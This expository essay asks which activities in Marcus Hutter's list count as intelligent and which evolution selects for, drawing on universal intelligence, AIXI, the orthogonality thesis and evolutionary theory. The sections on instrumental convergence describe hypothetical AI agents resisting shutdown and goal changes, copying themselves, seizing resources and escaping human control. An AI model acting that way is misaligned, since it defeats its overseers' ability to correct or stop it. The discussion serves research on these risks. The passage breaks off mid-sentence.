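# Which activities count as intelligent, and which activities evolution selects for

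## The list of activities and the two questions asked about it

People ascribe intelligence to humans, some other animals and increasingly machines, though researchers have never agreed on what it is. In natural selection, a population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Creatures that people call intelligent stay alive, learn, gather power and spread. One can ask of each such activity whether it has anything to do with intelligence or whether evolution simply favours creatures that do it.

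Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, put the matter this way in a talk in 2012. One of his slides listed ten activities:

- self-preservation
- self-replication
- spreading, as far as colonising the universe
- creating better intelligences
- learning as much as possible
- understanding the universe
- maximising power
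- transforming matter, perhaps into computronium (the best computer that physics allows for a given amount of matter)
- maximum self-sufficiency
- the search for the meaning of life

Hutter asked which of these activities are intelligent, and which of them evolution selects for.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a paper from the same year, explains where the list came from. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued in 2010 that machine intelligence might "explode", meaning rise rapidly to far above the human level. Chalmers avoided defining intelligence, since his argument needed only that many capacities correlate with it and that those capacities might grow. Hutter mostly accepted this but complained that it gives no idea of what a society of extremely intelligent beings would look like. So he asked what such beings would do, and offered the list as possible answers, each followed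 by a question mark.

The slide mentions colonising the universe, but in the paper Hutter writes only "Spreading?". He also asks only which activities people could regard as intelligence or which correlate positively with it there. The question about evolution appears on the slide.

The second question matters because its answer can differ from the answer to the first. Hutter, for example, writes that in the primate line that led to humans, higher intelligence raised an individual's chance of survival and number of offspring until recently. Among people today, he writes, it goes with power and economic success, but also with having fewer children. If he is right about both periods, selection may no longer favour an ability it once favoured, even though the ability itself has stayed the same.

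### What "counts as intelligent" can mean

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They conceded that it is hard to call any of them objectively correct, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026) judges candidate definitions by their fruitfulness, meaning how many scientific theories will eventually connect with them. Because that can't be known yet, testability has to stand in for it for now. For example, the brain's total electrical activity over some period would be a poor definition, because current technology can hardly measure it.

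Any disagreement over Hutter's list is therefore partly about what the word "intelligent" means. But people who say that an activity "counts as intelligent" may be making any of four claims, and only one of them depends entirely on the definition.

They may mean that the activity is part of what intelligence is. In one of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, the AI researcher Roger Schank says that intelligence means getting better over time. By this definition, a system that learns is intelligent whatever it does with what it learns. Kevin Warwick, a researcher in cybernetics, defined intelligence as "the mental ability to sustain successful life", which makes something close to self-preservation part of intelligence. No experiment could refute either definition, so one can only argue that a different one is more useful or closer to what people ordinarily mean.

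They may instead mean that the activity is a good means to a goal. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a crow or a chess program. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. The same activity can be either. One student learns Italian because she loves the language, while another learns it to get a job in Rome and has no reason to continue if the job turns out to need only English. The engineer James Albus included this distinction in his definition of intelligence, in which success means achieving subgoals that support a system's ultimate goal. In this sense, whether maximising power is intelligent depends on the goal. Running for parliament would not help a hermit who wants silence. Once the goal is fixed, researchers can test the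 claim by letting some agents seek power, preventing others from doing so, and comparing how often each group reaches the goal.

A third possibility is that the activity correlates with intelligence. In a primary school, the children with the biggest feet read best because feet and reading ability both grow with age, but that doesn't make having big feet part of reading ability. Establishing a correlation requires a population and a measure of intelligence that does not already include the activity. Hutter's wording in the paper covers both this claim and the claim about what intelligence is, but a reader can agree that power correlates with intelligence without agreeing that seeking power is intelligent.

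Finally, people may mean that the activity proves intelligence, so that anyone who observes it may infer a mind behind it. The strength of that inference depends on how much more often intelligent things do the activity than unintelligent ones. Suppose that 95 of every 100 intelligent agents avoid their own destruction, and that 90 of every 100 unintelligent ones do too. Seeing something avoid destruction then multiplies the odds that it is intelligent by 95/90, or about 1.06, which makes it very weak evidence. Now suppose that only 5 in 100 intelligent agents ever write down a physical law that predicts new observations, but that 1 in 100,000 unintelligent ones does. Seeing something write down such a law multiplies the odds by 5,000, which makes it strong evidence even though most intelligent agents never do it.

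Whether "learning as much as possible" counts as intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Schank's definition makes learning central. Hutter, however, says that producing one true statement after another, without ranking or using them, is "not too intelligent", and that the automated theorem provers of his day could already do it. He concludes that rationality seems hard to define without a goal, and that if rationality is reasoning towards a goal, there is no intelligence without goals. Someone who accepts this will want to know what the learning is for before calling it intelligent.

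### What evolution selects for

In standard accounts, natural selection has three ingredients: individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential propagation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes this formula from the biologist Richard Lewontin and an illustration from Darwin. Wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so fewer of them starve, and their offspring inherit their long legs. Over many generations, the population becomes mostly long-legged.

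The formula does not handle some unusual cases well. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, took variation, heredity and fitness differences as the core of the usual statements but found counterexamples to them. In one, two variants leave the same number of offspring per parent and differ only in how soon they breed. If each parent leaves two offspring and dies, and one variant does this twice a year and the other once, then after a year a single fast breeder has four descendants and a slow one has two. The fast variant takes over even though its members have no more offspring each, so a count of offspring has to specify a period of time.

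None of the three ingredients requires a living organism. Richard Dawkins applied evolutionary theory to anything that gets copied, including ideas and habits, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies it to programs that write their own successors. In that paper, a program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that humans allot to its descendants. Evolution works only on heritable tendencies to do things, so a useful trick that dies with its inventor plays no further part in it.

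Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves. If it meant the actual number, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a healthy animal can be fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds.

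Even the average number of offspring can be misleading. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but the numbers multiply over generations, so after two years the steady type has 2 × 2 = 4 descendants and the variable type has 1 × 3 = 3, and the gap keeps widening. Family size can also be misleading, because a bird that hatches too many chicks may spread the food too thinly and lose them all, when a smaller brood would have survived.

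These complications apply directly to self-replication, one of the ten activities in Hutter's list. Evolution favours leaving lasting descendants. A tendency to replicate as fast as possible is only one trait, and it can lower fitness, as the overcrowded nest shows. It is therefore not obvious that evolution selects for self-replication, even though it is much closer to the definition of fitness than the other nine activities are. For learning, power or self-sufficiency, the answer does not even seem obvious and needs investigation.

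### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A trait can spread without benefiting the organisms that have it. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection of" and "selection for" to describe this, and he explains them with hearts in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). In his example, only some animals in a population have hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Some generations later, every animal has a heart. Pumping and thumping have spread equally, but only pumping helped the animals survive. There was therefore selection *of* both traits, but selection *for* pumping alone.

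Sober (2008) writes in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that there is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for the trait when having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better. Sober's original illustration, described in *From Toys to Games*, was a child's toy in which balls of several sizes and colours sit above a stack of platforms, each with smaller holes than the one above. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, even though the toy sorts by size.

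In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that the distinction applies in nature. They argued that if two traits always occur together, a mindless process cannot select for one and not the other. To do so it would need either intentions or laws about which traits succeed, and they held that there are neither. Sober replied that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal relation, which biologists can test by separating the traits. They can ask how animals fare when their hearts pump silently, or when they thump without pumping, and geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two linked genes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that science can tell which of two traits causes reproductive success. Under Sober's definition, this means accepting that science can tell which trait was selected for.

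The answers depend heavily on context, and Sober builds this into his definition, which always refers to a particular population. His favourite example is the sex ratio. Where males outnumber females, mating is random, and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, there is selection for producing daughters, because the average daughter will leave more offspring than the average son. If females outnumber males instead, there is selection for producing sons. Similarly, the question "Does evolution select for maximising power?" is incomplete until someone specifies the population and its environment.

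The distinction could also explain the oddest entry on Hutter's list, the search for the meaning of life. Suppose that better reasoning helped early humans find food, and that creatures who reason well cannot help wondering why they exist. The search for meaning would then have spread along with reasoning without itself helping anyone find food, just as the heart's thump spread along with its ability to pump blood. This is an empirical matter, and the fact that humans everywhere ask about the meaning of life cannot settle it.

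### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist and science writer who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a formula around 1970 that splits any change in a trait's average into two parts. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, simplified a little, it runs:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

$z$ is an individual's value for the trait, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average from parents to offspring. Relative fitness, $w$, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring. The first term measures selection. It is the covariance of fitness with the trait, which equals the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$, and it is positive when individuals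 with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term measures imperfect inheritance and is the average of $\Delta z$ weighted by fitness.

Suppose half the members of a population have some trait, so that $z = 1$ for them and $z = 0$ for the rest. Members with the trait leave three offspring each and the others leave one. The average is two, so relative fitness $w$ is 3/2 = 1.5 for members with the trait and 1/2 = 0.5 for the others. The average of $w$ times $z$ is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0 = 0.75. Relative fitness always averages 1, and $z$ averages 0.5, so the covariance is 0.75 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. With perfect inheritance, $\Delta z$ is zero for everyone, so the second term is zero. The trait's share therefore rises by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75. Counting offspring gives the same result. Of 100 parents, the 50 with the trait leave 150 offspring and the other 50 leave 50, so 150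 of the 200 offspring, or three quarters, have the trait.

If inheritance fails a third of the time, one in three offspring of parents with the trait lacks it. For those parents $\Delta z$ is −1/3, and the second term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−1/3) = −0.25. The two terms cancel, so the trait stays at one half indefinitely, even though selection is as strong as before. A population that shows no change may therefore be under strong selection.

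The selection term also shrinks as a trait spreads. With perfect inheritance, the share of individuals with the trait rises from 0.75 to 0.90 in the next generation, a gain of 0.15, and then to about 0.96, a gain of only about 0.06. When everybody has the trait, the covariance is zero because individuals no longer differ in it. We therefore cannot infer past selection from present numbers for an activity that nearly all living things perform, such as self-preservation. To measure selection on it, we would have to find or breed individuals that do less of it.

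Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population but predicts nothing without further assumptions. It also doesn't distinguish traits that cause reproductive success from traits that merely accompany those causes. In the worked example, the covariance is 0.25 whether the trait is a pumping heart or the thumping noise, so the first term records selection *of* a trait. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, makes the general point that splits of this kind are pure algebra, and causes enter only when someone decides what to hold fixed and what to vary. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, likewise require a causal model before interpreting the terms as causes. The details remain in dispute, and Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal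 Interpretation*, rejects their treatment. But none of this justifies inferring that evolution selected for cleverness from the fact that clever animals left more descendants.

### Four combinations and four answers

Two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations, and it is easy to find an activity that plausibly fits each. In the table, an activity is "intelligent" if it is a good way to achieve the agent's own goal. Under another of the four meanings of the word, some of the examples would fit a different combination.

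| | Evolution selects for it | Evolution does not select for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent** | A young monkey learns which fruits are poisonous | A couple who want no children use contraception reliably |
| **Not intelligent** | A dandelion scatters its seeds | A moth circles a lamp until it is exhausted |

Whether an activity is intelligent is a separate question from whether evolution selects for it. The couple, for example, plan well but leave no descendants, and the dandelion spreads across the lawn without planning.

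There are four main views on which of Hutter's ten activities count as intelligent and which evolution selects for. The first relies on the definition that Legg and Hutter distilled from their collection, which is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An activity is then intelligent only so far as it serves an agent's goals, whatever they are. On the second view, much of the list is due to selection. Hutter offers an argument for this when he writes that competition over scarce resources will breed agents that want resources. On the third view, the two questions don't have separate answers, because surviving and replicating are intelligence in its most basic form. On the fourth, learning and understanding are what intelligence does, and survival and power are at most its conditions or by-products.

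## The view that an activity is intelligent only as a means to a goal

None of the ten listed activities is intelligent in itself by Legg and Hutter's definition. Staying alive, for example, is intelligent for someone who has to be alive to carry out her plans. But a firefighter who wants above all to get a child out of a burning house may act just as intelligently by going in, even though she may die.

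The view is attractive mainly because it explains why such different abilities count as parts of intelligence. Psychologists often define intelligence as a list of abilities, such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that an agent without one of these would achieve its goals in fewer circumstances. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, which leaves room for others that humans lack. Because only results matter, they can compare a dog, a fly and a chatbot without asking how each one works inside.

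The view also distinguishes intelligence from evolutionary success. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Succeeding by luck doesn't make an act intelligent either. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round thirteen. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer, even though it gets the player killed, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

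### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a numerical measure called universal intelligence. In their model, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round while the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins a dollar. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. An agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

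The agent's score combines its results in every environment of this kind:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
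- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want agents to profit from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58, which hardly anyone would predict.

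Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions led to rewards after each observation scores higher. Planning raises the score further. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one round ahead will never choose to climb.

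AIXI, an agent Hutter first described in 2000, has the highest possible score. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments it might be in and weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits AIXI's observations so far. It then takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as combining two theories. Decision theory determines how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities, and universal induction supplies them when it doesn't. No computer can run AIXI, since no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) nevertheless calls it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

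AIXI's definition doesn't mention survival, power or knowledge. AIXI will pursue any of them, but only when doing so raises its expected reward. Hutter's slides likewise treat learning and understanding as abilities that the definition already includes because they help agents succeed.

### The choice of weights

Suppose only two environments matter: a minefield, where agents do best by keeping to known paths, and an orchard, where they do best by wandering. A cautious agent scores 0.8 in the minefield and 0.2 in the orchard, while a reckless one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the shortest program for the minefield is one bit long and the shortest for the orchard is two, the minefield has a weight of 1/2 and the orchard 1/4. On another reference machine, the lengths could be reversed.

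| | Minefield | Orchard | Score if the minefield weighs 1/2 and the orchard 1/4 | Score if the minefield weighs 1/4 and the orchard 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious agent** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| **Reckless agent** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 + 0.225 = 0.425 | 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 |

The cautious agent is more intelligent than the other under the first weighting and less intelligent under the second, although neither agent has changed. It scores higher only if the minefield has more than 1.75 times the weight of the orchard. A one-bit difference in program length decides which agent scores higher, so caution is intelligent only relative to a weighting.

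In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved that for any environment, some reference machine gives it half of all the possible weight and leaves almost nothing for the rest. To build such a machine, he modifies an existing one so that the one-bit program "1" simulates the chosen environment and every other program must begin with a long string of zeros. With eleven zeros, all other environments together weigh less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue becomes one of the most intelligent agents possible, even though the modified machine can compute exactly what the original could.

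Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. For many purposes that difference hardly matters, but universal intelligence weights each environment by $2^{-K}$, so eleven extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2,048.

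Hutter later helped to make the objection much stronger. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They then give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it acts. An AIXI with these weights will do nothing, provided that this yields at least a little reward. It never discovers that acting is not punished this way, because it could find out only by acting and risking all future reward. With a worse rule, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value on the original machine. Conversely, there is a machine on which "do nothing" scores close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

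*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes another odd effect of the weighting. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost all of an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

Defenders reply that only strange machines give strange results. Legg and Joel Veness tested this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by drawing random programs from one simple machine and running agents in the resulting environments. The results looked sensible and stayed much the same when they made small changes to the machine. This is encouraging, but they acknowledged that it is a single data point. Nobody has found a neutral way to say which machines are ordinary. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried to identify them by how short a program each machine needs to simulate the others, but the attempt failed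 because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. An agent that explores more can overcome bad weights, but only by taking risks that it expects to turn out very badly.

Hibbard proposed describing environments in an ordinary programming language and excluding very short programs, so that no single environment dominates. He also proved that if all environments of a given size have equal weight and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score. Agents in these environments can't use past observations to predict what comes next, so learning is useless. A measure that ranks agents must therefore give some environments a higher probability than others.

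These results rule out a single objective ranking for all possible agents. They are a much weaker objection to the view that activities are intelligent only as means to a goal. On that view, anyone who calls caution or exploration intelligent already has to say what the agent wants. Given these results, they also have to say what sort of world the agent is likely to face, and there is plenty of evidence about that for a human or a robot on Earth.

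### Minds that don't pursue a reward

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has doubted that maximising reward describes advanced minds well. People don't seem to add up their experiences into one total and maximise it. A scientist, for example, may turn down a prize because she would rather finish an experiment. But Goertzel still gives goals a role in intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote his definition of it as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".

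Legg and Hutter answer that reward is only a way to tell an agent its goal when one can't explain it in words. A trainer can use treats to teach a dog all sorts of tricks, even though in a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats. This is a good defence of using rewards in a test, but it doesn't show that an agent outside the test has anything like a reward to maximise. If it doesn't, the score may be little help in predicting what the agent will do.

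One can also describe goals without mentioning reward. The philosopher Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If an agent ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals. By this test, people have many goals, some of which conflict, and one can ask which of them each activity serves.

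*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computing capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. Setting it aside seems right for Hutter's list, because we can't tell from an agent's capacity alone whether using it to colonise a galaxy is clever.

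### The orthogonality thesis

A measure of intelligence that takes goals as given leaves open which goals intelligent agents will have. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate more and more digits of pi.

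The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes the kettle has boiled will make tea only if they want some. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without gaining a new final goal. Bostrom's thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as beliefs about what is morally right, do motivate people. An agent might have a stronger desire that overrides those beliefs, or it might be very good at planning without ever forming them.

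Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that the man could still be superb at arranging his affairs so that all his suffering falls on Tuesdays. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only this kind of skill.

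Armstrong defends the thesis but admits that "taken literally, [it] is false". An agent that wants to be stupid is unlikely to stay intelligent for long. An agent also could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

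The argument begins with AIXI, which maximises whatever reward it is given. AIXI is impossible to build, so Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent succeeded, the machine would be intelligent and have that goal. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal for which every such attempt would fail, even one by a human society that badly wanted such a machine and had a million years and huge resources. Armstrong adds that a superintelligence able to answer questions accurately could advise a human-level machine with any goal, and the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal.

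This is a good argument that such agents are possible. It gives little information about how common they would be, and Armstrong concedes that it does not prove the thesis for the machines people could build.

### The frame problem

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, attacks the thesis on this practical ground in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, there is no limit to the number of events that might happen next.

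Living things cope because they ignore nearly everything. An animal notices dangers and food, and it spits out a bitter berry without first working out the berry's chemistry. Heylighen calls the values that guide these responses "relevance filters", and argues that because knowledge and values evolved together, the values can't be removed without damaging the intelligence. Language models, AI systems that learn to predict text, get their filters from human writing. He argues that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose humans as raw material, because nothing it learned makes that a plausible next step. An agent with a single fixed goal and no such filters would have too many possibilities to consider.

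Heylighen is right that no agent can search everything, so an intelligent agent needs some filter. That filter can be specific to the agent's goal. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and its way of picking out promising moves had nothing to do with human morality. Heylighen would answer that chess methods don't carry over to an open world, which requires something much richer. Even so, the same filter can often serve opposite goals. An auditor looking for fraud and an embezzler hiding it need much the same sense of which entries in the accounts matter.

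Heylighen's argument is more convincing as an account of how particular systems get their goals. If the easiest way to give a machine common sense is to train it on human writing, it will probably pick up human values too, and its intelligence and goals will then be correlated. That is compatible with Armstrong's narrower thesis, which is about what can exist. Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex to use, but this answers only part of the objection, because Heylighen thinks that even a simple goal becomes unmanageable when an agent has to trace all its consequences.

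### Goals that serve most other goals

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents would behave alike in several ways even if their final goals could be almost anything. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he used "drives" for tendencies that will appear in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns, though nobody has a drive to do so. He instead uses the term "instrumental convergence", meaning that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

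Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to avoid being unplugged even though it doesn't value its own existence. Suppose it would win 10,000 games in its lifetime if left running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it before the first one. If it does nothing, its expected total is 9,000 wins. A precaution that halves the risk but takes up the time of 100 wins raises this to 0.95 × 9,900 = 9,405. If the same precaution takes up the time of 1,000 wins, the total falls to 0.95 × 9,000 = 8,550, so the robot does better to accept the risk. The argument therefore gives the robot a reason to protect itself only when doing so increases its expected wins. It also requires a goal that extends some way into the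 future, as Bostrom stipulates.

The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts too, because dividing its time would mean winning less chess. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals even more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. But he notes that an agent may change its goals to win a trading partner's trust, or because storing a rarely used part of them takes too many resources. People also change their goals, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child.

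The same concern gives a robot reason to copy itself. Omohundro argues that a robot with many copies in different places loses less when an accident destroys one of them, and that several copies may achieve more than one could. Each copy would still have some reason to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

The case for self-improvement is that a better mind makes better decisions on any subject. Omohundro adds that an agent should improve itself early, because it makes the effort once and benefits for the rest of its life. Yet an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

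How much an agent should learn depends on the value of the information, which decision theorists define as the improvement in expected results from having it. Hutter's slides include a table of losses in which an umbrella causes its owner 0.1 of inconvenience on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while sunglasses cause none in the sun and 1.0 in the rain. If rain and sun are equally likely, the umbrella is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.20. Someone with a perfect forecast would take the sunglasses on sunny days and the umbrella on rainy ones, which reduces the average loss to 0.15, so the forecast is worth 0.05. A forecast for a city the person will never visit is worth nothing, because it cannot change any of their decisions.

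Resources are useful for almost any goal. The chess robot could use money for tutors and computers for analysis, and Omohundro observes that most resources are in space. Bostrom argues that an agent without serious rivals could settle much of the observable universe by launching one successful self-copying spacecraft. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences or calculate better plans. A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour either. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, if it valued no other available action more. The reasoning is weaker for agents that lack the technology or face rivals, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how competition between superintelligences would change it.

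Heylighen rejects this half of the view as well. He points out that nobody could list every possible obstacle to making paperclips, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and sunspots, let alone remove them all. But an agent can benefit from dealing with the obstacles it thinks most likely without a complete list, just as a shopkeeper can benefit from buying a lock without considering every possible burglary.

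These arguments are informal and depend heavily on the word "most" in "most goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the claim about power more carefully, as a default tendency among instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals. Researchers have since formalized parts of the claim as theorems and tested parts of it in experiments.

### What this view says about the ten activities

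The arguments cover most of Hutter's list, but rarely in the form in which he wrote it.

| Activity | When it is a good means | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can do more for its goal by being around later | The goal calls for a sacrifice, or a copy would do as well |
| Self-replication | Copies share the work and guard against accidents | Copies cost more than they add, or might not keep the goal |
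| Spreading through the universe | Spacecraft are cheap and nobody else is in the way | The agent lacks the technology, or rivals got there first |
| Creating better intelligences | They will pursue the agent's own goal | They might pursue another |
| Learning as much as possible | The knowledge could improve a decision | It could not, or it costs too much to acquire |
| Understanding the universe | It leads to better predictions or technology | The agent already knows enough for its purposes |
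| Maximising power | More power makes success likelier | Getting it costs more than it is worth |
| Transforming matter | The agent can turn it into something the goal needs | The goal needs the matter left as it is |
| Maximum self-sufficiency | Others might cut off help or supplies | Trade and advice are cheaper |
| Search for the meaning of life | Only if the answer happens to serve the goal | In most other cases |

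Most of the difficulty comes from the words "as much as possible" and "maximum". Learning is useful for nearly any goal, but few goals require learning everything, and an agent that spent its whole life studying would never use what it learned. Similarly, making as much computronium as possible suits an agent that wants the digits of pi, since more computing produces more digits, but an agent that wants paperclips must eventually turn some of its matter into paperclips.

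Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning partly supports self-sufficiency, though neither argues for it as such. An agent that depends on others for electricity is easy to stop, but Omohundro's agents trade when it suits them and Bostrom's can rely on experts. How self-sufficient an agent should be depends on how much it can trust its suppliers.

This view gives the least support to the search for the meaning of life. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity and spiritual contemplation among the values that people associate with wisdom, but says we should not expect every superintelligence to share them. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi does not need to know what life means to pursue that goal. A person might need an answer before she can decide what to live for, but she would then be choosing a final goal, and this view offers no standard for choosing one intelligently. People who think that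 an intelligent agent would question its goals therefore find the view incomplete.

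## The view that these activities come from selection, not intelligence

If intelligence leaves an agent's final goals open, the goals must come from something else, and for living things the obvious source is natural selection. Animals flee danger, breed and fight over territory because they descend from animals that did so, and many of them have very small brains. On the second view, self-preservation, self-replication, spreading and power are on Hutter's list because selection favors them. People associate them with intelligence because, until recently, every intelligent creature they had met had evolved.

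### How competition could breed a goal

Hutter sets his argument in a virtual world whose inhabitants are intelligent programs. People can give the first programs any goals they like, but they lose control once the programs build programs of their own. From then on, Hutter expects four things to happen:

1. The programs compete for computing resources, which are limited.
2. Programs whose goal is to acquire resources get more of them than programs with other goals.
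3. The programs with more resources spread, and the others perish.
4. Soon almost every program has the goal of acquiring resources.

Enlarging the supply doesn't help for long, because the inhabitants quickly use it up. Hutter expects the survivors to be hostile only when hostility benefits them. Similarly, he thinks present-day societies have mostly replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

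Even a small advantage is enough. Suppose resource-seekers begin as 1% of the population and grow by 10% a generation, while the rest grow by 5%. At the start there is one resource-seeker for every 99 others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The two groups are equal after $n$ generations, where

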